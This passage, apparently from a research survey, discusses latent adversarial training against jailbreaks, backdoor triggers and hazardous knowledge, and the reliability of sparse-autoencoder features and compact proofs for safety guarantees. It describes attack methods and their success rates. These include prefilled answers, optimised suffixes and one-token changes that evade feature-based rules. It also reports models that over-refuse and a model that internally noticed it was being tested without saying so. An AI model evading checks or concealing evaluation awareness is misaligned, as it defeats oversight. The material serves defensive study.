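| Attack | Original model | After refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
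| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Text optimised by computer (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus optimised text | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The last column combines LAT with perturbations of the embeddings, so it does not show how much LAT contributed. On Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding perturbations alone, which reduced every success rate to below 5%. The absolute rates are also uncertain. According to another grader, the rewriting attack succeeded against the original Llama 3 54% of the time instead of 8.9%, though the defences ranked similarly.

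In these experiments, Llama 3 scored slightly lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after the combined method (61.3%) than after refusal training alone (63.9%). The combined method needed nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training, far fewer than R2D2, a defence that searches for harmful text, which needed 6,558 times as many.

The second problem was removing backdoors when the developers know roughly what the bad behaviour is but not its trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues started from five models that gave harmful answers after a secret keyword, and a separate model scored the answers for safety. For one backdoored model, the average score with the keyword present was −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after LAT. The LAT-trained model scored 4.3 without the keyword, so the trigger still made its answers less safe. LAT also greatly improved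 the scores for the other backdoors, but the researchers go too far in suggesting that it solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.

The third problem was unlearning dangerous knowledge. A model initially scored 62.5% on a test of hazardous biology. Its score fell to 37.4% after a standard unlearning method and to 26.9% when LAT was added, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Sheshadri and colleagues then retrained the models on two examples for up to 20 steps, and the scores rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. LAT slowed the recovery, but most of the knowledge was evidently still in the model when its score was near chance.

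### Comparisons from 2026

Later researchers mostly used LAT as a baseline for their own methods. Their results confirm that it stops many attacks, but the loss of usefulness varies greatly. Assogba and colleagues applied it to four models. In the table, the safety score covers twelve kinds of jailbreak, and the usefulness score is the average of scores for knowledge, following instructions and fluent writing. All scores are out of 100.

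| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after | Instructions before | Instructions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 91.3 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 99.3 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 81.1 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 99.8 | 84.2 | 35.9 | 84.5 | 17.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 79.5 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 80.2 | 76.5 |

Qwen became considerably safer with almost no loss of ability, while Llama lost most of its ability to follow instructions. Llama's fluency score, which rates its replies to harmful requests, also fell from 99.8 to 31.6, so its near-perfect safety score partly reflects garbled replies. Using the same settings for every model may explain some of the variation. Layer 24 is near the end of the 26-layer Gemma model but only a little past the middle of the 42-layer one. A perturbation of length 6 may also be large for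 one model and small for another.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reported an even greater loss in Llama 2. LAT reduced the success rate of six kinds of attack to between 0% and 1%, but the model's score on harmless requests fell from 78% to 13%. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 0.63 to 0.19, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues had reported a fall from 0.63 to 0.59 for the same model. So much of the damage seems to depend on how developers tune LAT, and people who propose an alternative have less reason to tune it carefully.

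LAT also needs a lot of data. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard version uses 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 harmless ones. The harmless prompts are meant to preserve usefulness, but they do not prevent excessive refusal. In the paper's tests, a LAT-trained model refused 99% of harmless requests that sound harmful, while the original Qwen3 8B refused 53%.

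Their alternative keeps the latent perturbations but replaces the harmful prompts with 66 statements from personality tests. The model learns to answer "I do not agree with this statement" to sentences such as "I insult people", even under perturbations chosen to make it agree. This brought attack success on Qwen3 8B close to zero and raised refusals of harmless requests only to 66%. But in tests by Le and colleagues, Llama 3 trained with an earlier version of the method refused 97.3% of harmless requests, almost as many as the 99.6% for LAT.

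As controls, Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on statements with randomly shuffled answers and on statements about irrelevant traits, such as an interest in art. These models eventually resisted direct harmful requests too, but they lost far more of their general ability. A low attack rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to recognise harm, because damaging the model can produce the same result.

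Classifiers give cleaner evidence because they cannot block an attack by refusing to answer. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on language models trained to judge whether film reviews are positive. Adding optimised text to a review fooled an undefended Llama 3.1 8B classifier 97% of the time. The rate was 58% after R2D2, 8% after embedding perturbations and 2% after LAT, which used about a twentieth of R2D2's computation per step. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98% to 95%. The attack also succeeded least often after LAT on the other two models tested.

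### Reachable and unreachable activations

Casper and colleagues suggest that LAT might support stronger assurances than ordinary adversarial training, because an attack on activations has more freedom than an attack on inputs. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. A harmful input affects the output only through the activations it causes.
2. The ball of allowed perturbations contains those activations.
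3. The search finds the worst point in the ball, and training makes the model behave well there.
4. This resistance carries over from the training examples to failures that nobody has seen.

The first premise is true by construction if "activations" means all the activations at one layer, including those for every token of the prompt and of the answer so far. But Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt's tokens, because the search and the training use different answers. In a real attack, a changed prompt also affects the activations of the answer's tokens, since earlier layers pass information forward. Perturbing the embeddings as well lets such changes spread through all the layers. This still leaves out attacks in which someone supplies the start of the answer. In the Llama 3 results, these attacks had the highest success rate after training, 6.8%, although they had also been the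 most successful before it.

The second premise is much more doubtful. Many jailbreaks surround a request with long text, and the extra tokens take it outside the ball, as they do with the certificates for embeddings. Even for prompts of equal length, the ball may have the wrong shape.

An example with one input shows both ways the shape can be wrong. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let f(x) = (relu(x), relu(−x)). An activation is reachable if some input produces it. At least one of the two numbers in f(x) is always zero, so every point with two positive numbers is unreachable. Let b be the second number and let the model's margin be 0.5 − b, so the model fails whenever b exceeds 0.5.

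Training starts from x = 0.5, whose activation is (0.5, 0). In a ball of radius 0.6 around this activation, the worst point is (0.5, 0.6), where the margin is −0.1. No input produces that activation, so the failure there could never occur. Suppose training raises the margin to 0.7 − b. The model now passes everywhere in the ball, but it fails on the real input x = −0.8, where the activation is (0, 0.8) and the margin is −0.1. This activation is outside the ball, 0.94 from the center.

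The training reduced the range of inputs on which the model failed, from every x below −0.5 to only x below −0.7. Casper and colleagues regard unreachable activations as an advantage because they can expose a weakness that the model also has on real inputs, even when nobody can find those inputs. But the training may not generalise to those inputs, and a guarantee would require the ball to contain every activation that matters.

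Enlarging the ball brings back the conflict between specifications that arose with pixels. Suppose the ball around the activations of "How do I kill a person?" also contains those of "How do I kill a process?", a harmless question about computers. LAT trains the model to refuse everywhere in the ball, but the harmless training data may require it to answer the second question. If many harmless requests lie inside such balls, this conflict could explain the 99% refusal rate.

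Researchers have tried to improve the shape of the ball. Sheshadri and colleagues call a round ball "arguably unnatural" because activations vary more in some directions than in others. In one unlearning experiment, they rescaled the space so that activations varied equally in all directions, and also used a lighter form of fine-tuning. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. Casper and colleagues found no clear benefit from a similar rescaling. They also kept each perturbed activation within the range seen in the current batch of examples, which rules out extreme values but not impossible combinations of values. Another option is to perturb only features found by a sparse autoencoder, though the readings of such features are themselves fragile.

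A more direct test would record how far known attacks move the activations at each trained layer. If a typical jailbreak moves them by 20, that shift lies outside a ball of radius 6, and any protection against it must come from generalisation.

### What sixteen gradient steps can miss

A gradient search follows the local slope, so it can settle on a point that is not the worst. Let the perturbation δ be a single number between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

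1 − δ/2 − 12.5 relu(−δ − 0.8).

The model fails for all δ below about −0.92. At δ = −1, for example, the margin is 1 + 0.5 − 2.5 = −1. A search that starts at δ = 0 misses this because the margin there falls as δ increases, so the search moves right and stops at δ = 1, where the margin is 0.5. Bound propagation could not miss this failure because it covers the whole interval. Starting the search from several random points would help, but in thousands of dimensions many searches can still miss a small region of failure.

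In an experiment by He and colleagues, the strength of the defence depended heavily on the model used to search for perturbations. To save computation, they searched on a reduced copy of the model, then trained the full model on the perturbations they found. When they searched on the full model instead, an attack on a small film-review classifier succeeded 26% of the time. The success rate was 33% when they removed the least important quarter of the units in certain layers of the copy, 89% when they removed half, and 95% when they removed a random quarter. Against a classifier with no defence, it was 97%.

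The reduced copies still produced perturbations, and training went ahead as usual. He and colleagues compared different ways of choosing which quarter to remove, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed high for all of them, including those that left the classifier with almost no protection against attack. Developers therefore cannot tell how well the search worked from ordinary tests or from successful training. They have to attack the finished model with a different and preferably stronger method.

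### Failures outside the training data

Even a perfect search would cover only the balls around the training examples. The fourth premise extends the result to everything outside them, but the evidence for this premise is mixed.

The best evidence for this training is that it helps on tests very different from the training data. LAT improved resistance to 18 kinds of image attack that it had not used in training. The training on 66 personality statements included no harmful requests, yet it protected models against several kinds of jailbreak. When Le and colleagues tested their version on collections of harmful requests, the average share that the model handled wrongly fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. Some of this transfer may be real, but a model that refuses nearly everything that sounds dangerous would also do well on the jailbreak and harmful-request tests.

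Some evidence counts against the premise. Sheshadri and colleagues still got harmful answers from their most robust Llama 3 model through manual attacks, for example by presenting a request as a question about history. Merzouk and colleagues likewise show a LAT-trained Qwen3 8B giving instructions for making an illegal drug. The entrenched trojans are more worrying because they show that the training can strengthen a failure it was meant to remove. Developers who did not know the trigger could not have detected this by testing the model's behaviour.

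Random testing can bound the average failure rate of any model, including one trained with LAT, but not the worst case that Christiano and Hubinger wanted to address.

### Enclosing every reachable activation

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) introduced a related method for small image classifiers, called convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT). COLT closes the gap between the perturbed set and the reachable activations by starting from a set of inputs, such as all images within ε of a photograph, and deriving the set of activations from it.

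1. Use bound propagation to compute a convex set that contains every activation these images can produce at a given layer.
2. Search that set for a point on which the remaining layers give the wrong label.
3. Train the remaining layers on that point and keep the earlier ones fixed, so that the set does not move.
4. Go one layer deeper and repeat.

In the one-input example, if x is between −0.2 and 0.8, interval bounds place the first number between 0 and 0.8 and the second between 0 and 0.2. This box contains every activation these inputs can produce, along with some unreachable points, such as (0.8, 0.2). The original margin of 0.5 − b is at least 0.3 throughout the box, which proves that the model is right for every x in the range. The ball of radius 0.6 supported no such conclusion because it was not derived from a set of inputs.

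COLT searches by gradient, so it can miss the worst point. The certificate comes from a verifier that checks the finished network. Training makes the verifier's proof more likely to succeed because it removes failures at unreachable points, which would otherwise block the proof.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, Balunović and Vechev's 2020 network labelled 78.4% of test images correctly and had certificates for 60.5%. Their network for ε = 8/255 labelled 51.7% correctly and had certificates for 27.5%. The corresponding networks in the 2026 verification competition had certificates for 66% and 35%, so progress has been moderate. The 2020 network for the smaller ε had about 49,000 units and two million parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 4,000 times as many parameters.

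Applying this method to a chat model would be difficult for reasons besides size. In a deep transformer, the enclosing sets would contain so many unreachable activations that no useful model could behave well on all of them. The method also needs a precisely defined set of inputs to start from. Lists of synonyms can define one for simple rewordings, but nobody has a definition that covers all jailbreaks.

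A small prompt filter, about the size of the safeNLP classifiers, would be a more realistic target, although the embedding gap would remain.

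## What it means for an interpretability feature to be faithful

Latent adversarial training perturbs activations without asking what they mean. A specification over activations needs variables with known meanings, so that it can contain a rule such as

for all inputs, if the "deception" feature is above 0.5, the model refuses.

Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would supply meaningful latent variables for verification. As Paulo and Belrose recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), the idea was to list every feature in a model and then check safety properties, such as "a model will never lie". The result of such a check applies to the real model only if the features are faithful to it, and faithfulness can mean several things that do not imply one another.

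### From an activation to a list of features

An SAE turns an activation x, a list of N numbers, into a code z with one number for each of K features, where K is much larger than N. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, write the usual design as

encoder: z = σ(W(x − b))

decoder: x̂ = Dz + b′

Here W, D, b and b′ are learned. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, usually scaled to length 1. The function σ sets most of the code to zero, most often by keeping only the k largest entries (a TopK SAE). Training minimises the average of

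‖x − x̂‖²,

the squared length of what the reconstruction x̂ leaves out. Older SAEs use a ReLU for σ and add a penalty λ(z1 + … + zK) to this loss, known as an L1 penalty, to push entries towards zero. The penalty has side effects, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues set out to remove in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). For a single feature of true strength a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so the code understates the feature.

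Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "deception" with direction (1, 0), "money" with direction (0, 1), and "fraud" with direction (0.6, 0.8). Let b and b′ be zero, and let the encoder take the dot product of the activation with each direction. The activation (1, 2) then gives 1 for deception, 2 for money and 2.2 for fraud. If k = 1, the SAE keeps only fraud and reconstructs the activation as 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). The error is (−0.32, 0.24), which has squared length 0.16. The activation has squared length 5, so the SAE leaves out 3.2% of the squared length.

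### Five senses of faithfulness

| Sense | What has to hold | A guarantee that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | x̂ is close to x | A proof about reconstructions that an error allowance extends to real activations |
| Behaviour | The model's output stays the same when x̂ replaces x | A proof about the model run on its features, applied directly to the original model |
| Intervention | Changing a feature changes the output as its label predicts | A claim that suppressing a feature prevents a behaviour |
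| Label | The feature is active when its concept is present, and only then, on all inputs | A rule about a concept, such as deception |
| Uniqueness | No other dictionary fits as well, or at least new training runs find the same features | A claim that the list of features is complete |

An SAE can reconstruct an activation closely and still change the network's output. Suppose the later layers compute the margin 3x2 − 4x1 − 1. The margin is 1 for the activation (1, 2) but −1 for the reconstruction (1.32, 1.76), so the answer flips even though the squared error is only 3.2% of the activation's squared length. This happens because the later layers are most sensitive to the direction that the SAE dropped. A proof can allow for the error, but it then covers far fewer cases. The margin can change by 5 per unit of distance, so with an error of length 0.4, a proof about the reconstruction carries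 over to the original activation only where the reconstruction's margin is above 2. Conversely, if later layers ignore half of the activation's numbers, an SAE can lose that entire half without changing the output.

A feature's label can be wrong even if the model behaves identically on the reconstruction. Swapping the labels of a "deception" feature and a "money" feature makes both labels false without changing any calculation. Steering can also succeed with a poor label. If a feature labeled "fraud" is active on only half of the texts about fraud, adding its direction to the activation may still make the model talk about fraud every time.

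Uniqueness matters less for some guarantees than for others. A certificate about one fixed dictionary stays valid even if no other training run finds the same features. But an engineer who wants to show that a model has no feature for a dangerous concept needs to know that the dictionary has not missed it.

Each condition can hold on average or in the worst case. Researchers usually measure the average on ordinary text, but a proof about a set of inputs needs the condition to hold for every input in the set.

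### What a dictionary leaves out

Real dictionaries leave out more than the toy one. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time, on the activations of Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. They scaled every activation to length 1. The standard TopK version left out 16.6% of the squared length on average, and their most accurate version left out 14.8%. A typical leftover from the TopK version was therefore about 0.41 long, and an error allowance would have to be larger than that to cover the worst activation.

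Scores for behaviour look much better. A common one is "loss recovered", where 100% means the model predicts the next token as well as with the original activation, and 0% means it does as badly as when zeros replace the activation. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.5% for one dictionary with 16,384 features in Google's Gemma 2 2B, and 99.3% when that dictionary was trained on a hundredth of the data.

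These percentages overstate how good the reconstructions are because replacing an activation with zeros does enormous damage. If the model's loss is 2.0 normally and 12.0 with zeros, a reconstruction that raises it to 2.2 still recovers 98%. Yet a rise of 0.2 can make a language model much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth of the compute. Leo Gao, another SAE researcher, agreed in a reply that the zero baseline "gives misleadingly big numbers". Current dictionaries may do better than those of 2024, but comparing them with zeros still inflates their scores.

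Averaging the loss over ordinary text can also hide the failures that a safety proof is meant to rule out. If an SAE drops information that matters for one token in 10,000, and the loss on that token rises by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.0005.

### Steering and auditing

The best evidence that features can correspond to real parts of a model's computation comes from changing them. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts without training a sparse autoencoder. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories that showed one concept and 1,000 matched stories that showed its opposite. The direction is the difference between the average activations on the two sets.

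Scherbakov and colleagues then added these directions to the activations of three models while the models answered neutral prompts. Another model scored each answer for how well it expressed the concept, stayed on topic and read fluently. The combined scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, averaged between 1.18 and 1.27. When a user asked Qwen3 8B why it was better than similar systems, adding one direction made it call itself "the ultimate genius", and adding the opposite direction made it offer to explain its limitations.

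Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the output directions of single neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had put into a model.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used these descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions helped the researchers find cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this, and they confirmed these cases with independent methods.

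A feature must be much more faithful to support a proof than to be useful in an audit. An auditor who follows a misleading feature loses some time, and can still confirm a good lead by other means. But a proved rule about deception can be useless if a single feature fails to respond on an input where the model is deceptive. Steering experiments likewise show that a direction has the predicted effect at the strengths and on the prompts that researchers tried, but a claim about preventing the behaviour also requires evidence that it can't arise in any other way.

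### When a specific feature hides a general one

With k = 2, the toy dictionary can represent the activation (1, 2) exactly with either deception at strength 1 and money at strength 2, or money at 0.67 and fraud at 1.67. The strengths add up to 3 in the first code and 2.33 in the second, so an L1 penalty favours the second. The deception feature is then zero, although the activation still contains just as much of the deception direction.

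In feature absorption, other features take over part of a concept that its main feature should represent. Paulo and Belrose give an example from work by Chanin and colleagues. A dictionary may contain one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Because the second feature already covers "lion", the first may not activate on it. Someone who checked the first feature on a sample of words would probably still find that its label fits.

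For a specification, a feature that fails to activate is more dangerous than one with a noisy activation. A proved rule about deception would not cover fraud, one of the most important kinds of deception, just as the stop-sign rule does not cover signs that its detector misses. An engineer could rewrite the condition as "deception or fraud", but would first have to find every feature that absorbs part of the concept.

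More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference dictionaries trained on 500 million, and those trained on fewer tokens often had less absorption.

### Labels on unusual inputs

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features help detect harmful intent in prompts whose jailbreaks differ from those in the training data. They reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are classifiers that compute a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, with weights learned from labelled examples. Features that seemed easy to interpret often did not activate when their concept was present. The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

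Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple baselines matched SAEs at tasks such as spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data. The related post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks.

Probes have an advantage in these comparisons because they are trained for the question being asked, and SAEs are not. An SAE may still be useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. But whoever writes a specification does know, so if a probe detects harmful intent more reliably than SAE features, the probe is the better variable. A specification that uses the probe resembles the ones with concept detectors described earlier, and it has the same gap wherever the probe misses a case.

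The features an SAE finds most active can also change when the meaning of a text barely changes. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed one token of a short text and compared the most active features before and after. In Gemma 2 9B, with a 131,000-feature dictionary, changes chosen to disturb the SAE's activations left only about 20–30% of the original top features in place. Swapping a word for an ordinary synonym left 66–73% in place across five combinations of model and dictionary.

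The models' own activations still carried the main concept, although the list of active features had largely changed. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect concepts such as whether a prompt was harmful or whether a news headline concerned business. After the damaging one-token changes, the probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by less than 2 in nine of the twelve cases.

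This comparison is somewhat uneven because each probe tests for one broad concept, whereas the overlap counts all the top features, including some that a new word should change. The probes do not show that the activations were unchanged in every respect. The results for single features are more informative for a specification. Synonyms never switched any of the selected features on or off, but the chosen changes switched off about 90% of the features they targeted. A rule about one strongly active feature may therefore still apply after accidental rewording, but an attacker could often avoid it with a single token. The certificate would remain true but would not apply to the attacker's prompt, which would no longer meet its condition.

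A hard cutoff in the encoder may explain part of this fragility. In the toy dictionary with k = 1, the activation (0.7, 2.05) scores 2.06 for fraud and 2.05 for money, so the code contains only fraud. Moving the activation to (0.7, 2.15), a change of less than 5% of its length, gives scores of 2.14 for fraud and 2.15 for money, and the code switches to only money.

### Different training runs, different features

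The result of training depends on the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only these weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions had the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45° or less).

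In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features from separate training runs shared 30% of them. In Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of 33,000 shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in no other. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. Sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable across runs than TopK ones. Earlier studies of small dictionaries in GPT-2 had found that runs shared more than 90% of their features.

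Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to small groups of letters inside longer words. A single dictionary can therefore miss a meaningful feature that another run would have found, so failing to find a concept in one dictionary does not prove that the model lacks it.

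In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues measured how much agreement depends on data by matching smaller runs against a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE in Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features met the same strict test with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes, so an engineer who looked only at reconstruction would stop training long before the features had stabilized.

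Agreement between independent runs may be lower than these figures. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights.

More hopefully, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Ghosh and colleagues, found that unstable features carry little of the signal and cluster in small subspaces that recur between runs. In the toy example, one run might learn deception and money while another learns money and fraud. The two dictionaries differ in one feature, but both pairs of directions span the same plane. A specification could limit the activation's position in that plane, which would not depend on the run. However, the plane has no single label, so someone would still have to work out which part of it corresponds to deception.

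Directions built from labelled examples are far more stable. When Scherbakov and colleagues split each set of 1,000 stories in half, the directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.994 or more. With only 8 stories per side, the directions already separated new stories well, but their cosine similarity was only 0.39–0.47. Detecting a concept thus takes far less data than estimating its direction reliably. Both halves may still contain the same errors about a concept, because the same models wrote the stories in each. This is less of a worry because directions from one model's stories separated the other's almost perfectly.

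### When two dictionaries must agree

Nelson and colleagues show that even a fixed dictionary may not determine which features an input activates. They construct a dictionary for which, given any continuous encoder, another encoder reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs. The two codes for (1, 2) above illustrate this, since they use different features from the same dictionary.

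Their main positive result, from May 2026, gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree. It makes four assumptions.

1. Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation with a squared error of at most ε.
2. Features that occur together have clearly distinct directions. Take all the features active in either of two observed codes. For any strengths z′ of these features, the squared length of Dz′ must lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the squared length of z′.
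3. Features occur in varied combinations, so that no two of them always appear together.
4. Within each combination, the strengths vary freely enough to fill a region with positive volume.

The two dictionaries and their codes then match, apart from the order and sign of the features, with errors that shrink to zero as ε does. The toy dictionary violates the second assumption because its two codes for (1, 2) differ by (1, 1.33, −1.67), which is far from zero, but the decoder maps that difference to (0, 0).

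After a conference had accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues formalised the argument in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This revealed that their original fourth assumption was too weak, because it required only that each combination of features include one sufficiently varied batch of codes. Suppose two features always occur with strengths (t, t) or (t, 2t). A batch with one code of each kind is varied enough, but a second SAE could use one pair of features for the first kind and a different pair for the second. The codes for each pair would then lie along a single line, which is too little to determine both directions. The new assumption excludes this case because a few lines cannot fill a region. With it, small repairs restored the theorem. The Lean version covers non-probabilistic equivalents, so it checks the main parts of the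 argument but not the full statement.

Real SAEs fall some way short of the first assumption. The table shows four versions that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M. Each row after the first adds a change to the row above. Lower is better in the second and third columns, and higher is better in the last two. The fourth column measures how well removing features eliminates an unwanted correlation from a classifier. The last column is the number of features active in both of two runs divided by the number active in either.

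| SAE | Squared length left out | Next-token loss | Correlation removal | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 16.6% | 3.97 | 0.38 | 40% |
| Strengths can be negative | 17.7% | 4.00 | 0.33 | 63% |
| Penalty on similar directions | 17.9% | 4.00 | 0.35 | 53% |
| Encoder with several steps | 14.8% | 3.91 | 0.29 | 38% |

An overlap of 40% means that about 23 of the 40 active features match. The last version is the best at reconstruction and at preserving the model's behaviour, but the worst on the intervention test and in consistency across runs. Its low intervention score may be partly due to the test, which sets features to zero. This suits features that cannot be negative, because zero then clearly means the concept is absent.

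On artificial data, the same version left out 0.1% and its runs overlapped by 99.7%, as expected from the theorem. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training process causes most of the remaining problem on real activations.

Agreement between runs would not show that the features are the right ones. Nelson and colleagues say they cannot claim to recover the true concepts, or that agreement would extend beyond the training distribution. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested recovery by building artificial activations from known features, and their SAEs found only 9% of those features.

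### What interpretability groups said in 2026

Leading groups still use SAEs but now rely less on the idea of a complete dictionary. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, named Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example.

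A June 2026 post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still called SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduced a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially". The team used to aim mainly to break models down into interpretable components and explain how they interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words.

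Some researchers are returning to the model's own neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B at the interpretability company Goodfire that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main function, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describes neurons as sparse and predictable units that a short description can capture.

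Neurons would suit a specification better than SAE features in several ways. They are part of the model, so a verifier that uses every neuron in a layer has no reconstruction error, and the set of neurons doesn't depend on a second training run. But a specification would still depend on the neurons' labels. Cammarata's percentages vary with how much weight he gives to weak activations, and a worst-case proof must include weak activations. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

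A neuron's label can also depend on whether it describes what activates the neuron or what the neuron adds to the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons' effects on output and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention "John".

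## Proofs and bounds built on features and circuits

Interpretability researchers mostly check their explanations with experiments, such as the steering and reconstruction tests described above. A few groups have used explanations to prove statements about the original model. Their proofs account for what the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation weakens the result without making it false.

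### Compact proofs for a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Each input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks have one attention head and no other hidden layers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting weights, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

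There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so a computer can run a network on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. It takes about 2^47 (141 trillion) arithmetic operations, and sequences of eight numbers would require checking 16.8 million times as many cases.

A compact proof needs far fewer operations. It consists of a program that computes a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The explanation of the network only guides the choice of program. If the explanation is wrong, the program returns a lower number, which is still a valid bound.

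Gross and colleagues found that the attention head attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives, relative to the other numbers, by about 3.4. In the sequence (50, 49, 49, 49), the 50 gets about 53% of the attention, and in (50, 40, 40, 40) it gets more than 99.99%.

### How understanding cuts the cost

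The most accurate of the compact proofs uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Gross and colleagues call a sequence "pure" if it contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For example, the sequence (12, 50, 31, 20) has several related pure sequences, such as (12, 50, 12, 20) and (31, 50, 31, 20), which keep 50 as the largest number and 20 as the last. If the network outputs 50 for all of them, it must also output 50 for the original, because the original is effectively a blend of the pure cases.

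The program therefore checks at most 64^3, or 262,144, combinations of three numbers, and it can reuse most of its intermediate results. The amount of computation falls by a factor of about four million, and the proved accuracy is 95.3%. The network gets another 4.6% of sequences right, but the proof does not cover them.

Even triples would be too many to check for a real language model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion triples but only 2.5 billion pairs. Gross and colleagues therefore devised 100 strategies that consider only pairs and so need less computation. These strategies have to bound parts of the network separately and add up the worst cases, which may not be able to occur together.

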